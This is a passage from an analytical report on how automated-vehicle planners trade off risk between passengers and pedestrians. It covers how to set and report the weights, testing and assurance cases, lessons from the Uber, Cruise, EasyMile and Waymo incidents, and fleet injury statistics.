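The dial matters less if people stop owning the cars. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their systems for conditionally automated driving, in which a driver must be ready to take over, because of high costs and low demand. Some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in the same year. A robotaxi's operator chooses the settings for thousands of strangers, who can't inspect them and will probably never ask about them. The operator has a commercial reason to favour passengers, because they pay. Liability may give it a reason to favour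 pedestrians, because under German law a car's keeper must compensate accident victims even if nobody was at fault. But an operator that set its weights by expected compensation would give less weight to people on low incomes, whose lost earnings are smaller, and this would bring personal characteristics back into the weights.

That leaves a public body as the best candidate to set the main weights, at least those that balance people inside the car against people outside it. These weights affect everyone, since nobody can opt out of being a pedestrian, and if a public body set them, cars from different makers would treat the same person in the same way. The German Ethics Commission recommended an independent public agency to learn from accidents involving automated vehicles, and such an agency could also use what it learned to revise the weights. It would need access to the weights to do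 this, and the German decree already lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms.

### Reporting a range of weights

None of these sources supports a weight to two decimal places, so a manufacturer shouldn't report one that precisely. It is more honest to give the range of weights that leads to each decision, as the table does for the worked case.

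| Number to set | Swerve | Partial swerve | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's share in a weighted sum | Below 0.60 | Never | Above 0.60 |
| Pedestrian's threshold, if the pedestrian ranks first | Below 0.14 | 0.14 to just under 0.30 | 0.30 or more |
| Passenger's threshold, if the passenger ranks first | 0.20 or more | 0.13 to just under 0.20 | Below 0.13 |
| Discount on the pedestrian's risk for fault, with equal weights | Below 0.32 | Never | Above 0.32 |

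A regulator who believes the passenger's share should be between 0.30 and 0.50 can approve the swerve without settling on a figure. People who favour different shares within that range can approve it too, but the table shows that a share of 0.65 would change the choice of manoeuvre.

The risk estimates are also uncertain, which narrows the range of weights for which the decision is clear. Suppose the pedestrian's risk from braking could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, and the passenger's risk from swerving anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. The car is then certain to swerve only if the passenger's share is below about 0.43, and certain to brake only if it is above about 0.73. Between those values, the choice depends on which estimates are used, and some combinations favour the partial swerve. A share of 0.50 therefore no longer guarantees a swerve. At this point, better injury data would help more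 than further argument about the weight.

Ranges for single numbers can also mislead when a designer changes two at once. The car swerves with a passenger's share of 0.55 and no discount for fault, and also with equal weights and a discount of 0.20. With both changes it brakes, because the discount lowers the switching point for the passenger's share from about 0.60 to 0.54. If a manufacturer published the two ranges separately, each setting would look safe.

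For a weighted sum, the check takes little computation because each manoeuvre's score changes in a straight line as the passenger's share changes. A manoeuvre that is best at 0.30 and at 0.50 is therefore best everywhere between them. If there is also a discount, the manufacturer only needs to test the four combinations of the highest and lowest values of the share and the discount. It could do this for thousands of simulated emergencies and list the ones where the choice changes. The list should give the risks on both sides of each change, since a switch that moves the pedestrian's risk from 0.02 to 0.30 deserves more attention than one that moves it from 0.02 to 0.03. This shortcut fails for a neural network that takes the weights as an input, so the manufacturer has to test values in between as well.

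## Testing the planner and reading its failures

An assessor can use a range of weights to work out what a planner should do, but needs tests before release and a close look at failures afterwards to find out what the car does. Most safety tests produce one figure for the whole car, such as crashes per million miles. Assessing a conflict between two duties requires at least two figures, because a single total can improve while one group bears more of the risk.

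### Tests before release

The basic test runs the planner through thousands of simulated emergencies and ordinary encounters, and records the risk to each person separately. It should record these risks for the trajectories the planner rejected as well as the one it chose. In the worked case, the full table shows that swerving instead of braking cut the pedestrian's risk by 0.28 and raised the passenger's by 0.19, which a summary such as "the car swerved, total risk 0.22" leaves out. Suryana and colleagues also score each party separately, and they draw a triangular map of which trajectory wins under each combination of the three parties' weights.

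Removing a person from the scene is an easy and informative variation. If the car in the worked case has nobody aboard, only the pedestrian can be hurt, and the car should swerve. If it still brakes in its lane, something other than passenger safety must rank above the pedestrian's safety, perhaps the cost of repairs or a rule against hitting walls.

An assessor can also infer the planner's weights from the car's choices, which is useful if the planner is a neural network with no visible formula. Suppose the car brakes in the worked case, but swerves when a softer wall lowers the passenger's risk in the swerve from 0.20 to 0.10. If the planner uses a weighted sum, the passenger's share must be between about 0.60 and 0.76. More scenarios would narrow the range. If no single share fits all the choices, the planner is not applying fixed weights, and the developer should be able to explain what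 it does instead.

The selfish planner described earlier is a good baseline for the results if the comparison covers only scenarios where the two duties conflict. In other scenarios, a selfish planner and a fair one often choose the same trajectory, so including those scenarios hides the difference between the planners. A planner that matches the selfish one in nearly every conflict puts passengers first, regardless of its documented priorities.

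The other baseline is a careful human driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company, compares its cars' collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. This comparison can show whether the car brakes early enough, but not whom it should protect when braking isn't enough.

Developers should choose the standard for judging the car before the test. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* criticises a technical report on the 2023 Cruise crash for switching standards. The report excuses the car for accelerating towards a pedestrian because a computer could predict that she would be out of the way. It then excuses the car's late braking because a human couldn't have reacted that fast.

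Finally, the tests should vary the weights and the risk estimates, and feed the planner faulty sensor data. A tester can change an object's label every few tenths of a second, delay its detection by half a second, or remove a person from the data when they are beside the bumper. Similar faults contributed to two of the crashes described below, one of them fatal.

### An assurance case for the car's ethics

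Test results can't show that a car behaved as intended unless somebody wrote down the intention. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose doing this with an assurance case, a set of claims about a system with evidence for each and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. Engineers already use such cases for safety. In the ethical version, the main claim is that the car behaves, and continues to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate where it operates. Five claims support it:

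- The developers followed professional codes of conduct.
- They stated the car's ethical position explicitly, and it fits local law and social norms.
- The design requirements carry out that position.
- Evidence from tests shows that the car meets the requirements.
- The developers look for later behaviour that conflicts with the position, for instance after the software learns something new, and correct it as far as is reasonably practicable.

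The third claim relies on "risk profiles", which are policies about which risks to reduce first. Menon and Alexander describe ten. One reduces the most frequent harms first, another the most catastrophic, and another the harms to a chosen group, such as children. Two concern fairness, with the goal of either reducing every risk by a similar amount or bringing all risks to a similar level. A designer needs such a policy because UK law requires overall risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and several designs can meet that standard while distributing the risk differently.

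In the worked case, the stated position might be that an injury counts equally whoever suffers it. The requirement would be a passenger's share of 0.50, and the evidence would include a test in which the car swerves. If the car brakes instead, the assessor can report that it failed the requirement without reopening the moral argument.

The structure would still let a manufacturer thoroughly document a bad position, such as protecting its paying customers by putting everyone else at greater risk. Menon and Alexander allow this deliberately because they want self-interested motives to be visible, and they expect such a manufacturer to struggle to support the claim about social norms. They left a full case study of a real car to future work, so it is unclear how much an assurance case would change in practice.

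The evidence should include a log of every conflict the car meets on the road. For each conflict, an assessor needs the estimated risk to each person under each leading trajectory, the weights or ranking in use, any limit the car exceeded, and any action the software held back. Recording must also continue after an impact. The Cruise robotaxi sent its operators a 3-second video and then a 14-second one, neither of which showed the car dragging the pedestrian. The full 45-second recording was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but staff received no notification until 6:28, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

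### Tempe, 2018: a car that held back its brakes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling briefly on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

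It then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This happened whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden build-up of braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, though the car gave no alert when the pause began. Uber had introduced it because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres.

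If hard braking after the pause could still prevent the collision, the car would brake hard. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The planner gave priority to the rule against unnecessary hard braking. That rule protects people in the car and in vehicles behind, but here the pedestrian's safety should have come first. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop seriously injures somebody once in 1,000 times, and waiting a second when the pedestrian is real seriously injures somebody half the time. Braking at once is then safer if more than about one alarm in 500 is real. If fewer are real, the developer should fix the detector before putting the car on the road.

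Even so, the crash was mainly a failure of perception and prediction. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both limits. By the time the car recognised the danger, braking could only have reduced the harm, and the priority rule removed that last chance. Braking at a constant 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, or to between 50 and 55 km/h with the limit on build-up.

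Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even if it can't avoid a crash. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

### San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved too soon

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* assembles this timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

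The robotaxi was carrying no passengers, so the conflict was between its duties to the pedestrian under the car and to the traffic around it. After a collision, the car was supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. It followed the rule about getting out of the traffic lane, when it should have stayed still until it was clear where she was.

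The failure was partly one of perception. The car's body blocked the laser scanners' view of the area next to it, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person.

A missing rule contributed at least as much to the harm. The software had braked for an obstacle it classed as a possible pedestrian, but nothing then required it to wait for a human before moving. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have delayed traffic by only a few seconds. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design.

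The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and immediate braking would have prevented this first impact too. Instead the robotaxi sped up slightly, because it could no longer track her reliably after the other car hit her. It also did not account for a possible collision between her and the other car, even though the paths it had predicted for them could cross.

### Shuttles that stop too hard

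On 20 February 2020, a self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 11 km/h. One of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. The US vehicle safety regulator suspended passenger service on 16 shuttles made by the same company, EasyMile, in ten states. EasyMile said at the time that the shuttle had made an emergency stop "as it is programmed to do for safety", according to Insurance Journal (2020).

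The shuttle had no pedestrian to protect when it stopped. *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024), by the city's transport programme, Smart Columbus, attributes the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. This broke one of the shuttle's "safety chain" rules, which made it stop whenever conditions differed from those its makers had specified. Insects or another vehicle's exhaust could also make it stop suddenly.

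The shuttle followed the rule to stop at once when it should have stopped more gently. Braking at 2.4 metres per second squared, the limit that EU rules normally set for vehicles with standing passengers, it would have needed only about two metres to stop. That might be too far with a child directly in front, but it was fine for a small steering error on a clear road. The shuttle lacked a rule that matched the force of the stop to the reason for stopping.

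EasyMile adjusted the safety chain to make sudden stops less frequent. The plan for returning the shuttles to service also included seat belts, signs, recorded warnings and more training for the onboard operators. Seat belts are a particularly good remedy because they reduce the conflict between the two duties, letting a shuttle brake hard for a pedestrian with much less risk to its passengers. Smart Columbus (2020) acknowledged that the changes would not prevent all sudden stops.

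### Robotaxis that can't drive away

In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo robotaxi with three people inside. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car stayed still for about six minutes, until bystanders distracted him and he moved far enough away. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that Waymo's support staff had told the passengers they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby. The software didn't let the passengers take over the driving either.

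Similar incidents had happened before the January attack, which Waymo calls a rare occurrence. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and banged on its windows for about five minutes.

The rule against moving near a person took priority each time. That was probably right in the shorter incidents, because the passengers were behind locked doors and the Cruise crash shows how badly a car can injure someone beside it. The passenger in Los Angeles felt safe, and thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. But the cars applied the same rule to a man who was threatening to kill people as to someone asking for a phone number.

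A planner like Geisslinger and colleagues' could not tell these cases apart, because its harm model covers only collisions. Such a model assigns almost no risk to passengers in a stationary car, no matter how long someone hammers on the glass. The planner therefore fails because it doesn't estimate the danger from an attack, not because anyone deliberately chose to put the attacker first.

Suppose each minute of an attack carries a 1% chance that a passenger is seriously injured, and creeping away carries a 2% chance of seriously injuring the attacker. If both injuries are weighted equally, the car should leave if the attack seems likely to last more than another two minutes. On Kauppinen's view of responsibility, it should leave sooner, since the attacker created the danger. The car is poor at judging an attack, but support staff can talk to the passengers and may be able to see through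 the cameras. They could be allowed to move the car at walking pace after checking that nobody is in its path. This would still carry some risk for anybody next to the car, so it makes sense only for serious threats.

### What the fleet figures show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes that injured someone with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

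| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Across all types, there were 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The pedestrian figure rests on only seven crashes, but it is convincing because the reduction is still at least about 84% after allowing for chance in such a small count.

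Independent research supports this. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

These are large gains for people inside and outside the cars, but they don't show how the planner divides the remaining risk between them. Suppose a fleet meets ten emergencies like the worked case over a distance in which human drivers would have 60 serious-injury crashes, and has no other serious crashes. Always braking would seriously injure about three pedestrians, a 95% reduction from the human total, while always swerving would seriously injure about two passengers, a nearly identical reduction of 96%.

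Waymo's method makes it harder to see how injuries are divided between passengers and pedestrians. It counts each crash once, by the worst injury to anybody involved. Waymo chose this measure for a good reason, to include people outside its cars, but a crash that injures both a passenger and a pedestrian looks the same as one that injures only one of them. The company adds that federal crash reports don't contain enough information to calculate a rate of injured people. Driverless mileage also includes trips between customers, when the car is empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver in it.

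The airbag figures suggest that people in other vehicles have gained less than Waymo's own passengers, though they are only a rough guide. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were 82% less frequent than with human drivers, while those in which one went off in the Waymo itself were 95% less frequent. This gap could exist even if Waymo's cars don't push risk onto others, because a car that rarely runs into anything will mostly be in crashes where somebody else runs into it, and front airbags are more likely to go off in the vehicle that does the hitting.

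Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The share is larger mostly because Waymo's rate of other crashes is even further below the human rate. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, and that Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often. The larger share therefore doesn't by itself show that Waymo's cars endanger the people behind by braking suddenly.

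These figures omit some harms. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so a cyclist who swerves to avoid a robotaxi and falls isn't counted. The figures also don't include six minutes of terror in a stationary car. Rare failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. The woman the Cruise robotaxi dragged was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with one of the company's cars in over five million miles.

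### What operators disclose

Menon and Alexander argue that developers owe the public an account of any trade-off they make between groups, since people can't consent to a risk they don't know about. If developers design a car to put its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', they should tell both groups.

Waymo publishes more than its competitors, including crash data that outsiders can download and check. But its safety figures cover outcomes, not how the planner weighs a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's. The passengers in the January attack learned from a support line, while a man was hitting the windows, that the company wouldn't move the car. Uber explained action suppression to investigators after the death in Tempe, and the recorded warnings about sudden stops on EasyMile's shuttles came after a passenger fell.

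Cruise told regulators too little even after its crash, and California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff planned to show regulators the full video and answer questions, but didn't mention the dragging themselves, and poor internet connections probably kept regulators from seeing the video properly in three meetings. The law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead.

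A useful disclosure would be short. It could state the range of weights, the main limits, and what the car does after a collision or when somebody blocks its way. A company might fairly object that publishing exact trigger values would help people exploit the car, but people who block robotaxis have already worked out the general rule.

### Signs of failure and their probable causes

The same behaviour can have several causes, so an assessor should treat the causes in this table as places to start looking.

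| Sign | Probable cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing near a bystander or behind a parked van | Missing rule: waiting never counts as a cost or a danger | Lengthen the wait and see whether any score changes |
| Phantom braking | Perception: false detections. Or a missing rule: the same hard stop for every alarm | Compare the alarms with video, and trigger a minor internal fault on a clear road |
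| Late braking for a real person | Perception: lost tracking. Or priorities: too much weight on avoiding false alarms | Change the person's label repeatedly, and look for braking that the software held back |
| Flickering between plans | Risk estimates close to a switching point, with no margin for changing plans | Add small errors to the estimates and count the switches |
| Moving off straight after a collision | Missing rule: no wait for a human check | Hide a simulated person under or beside the car |
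| The same choices as a selfish planner in most conflicts | Priorities: the passenger's weight or the pedestrian's threshold is too high | Work out the weights from the car's choices |
| Hitting a pedestrian to avoid a wall with nobody aboard | Priorities: property or a rule about obstacles ranks above injury | Remove the cost of damage and repeat the test |
| More risk for children or people in the dark | Perception: a low detection probability shrinks their estimated risk | Put an adult and a child in the same position and compare the manoeuvres |
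| Other vehicles hitting the car from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars | Hard braking moves risk to the people behind | Compare rates per mile, not shares of all crashes |
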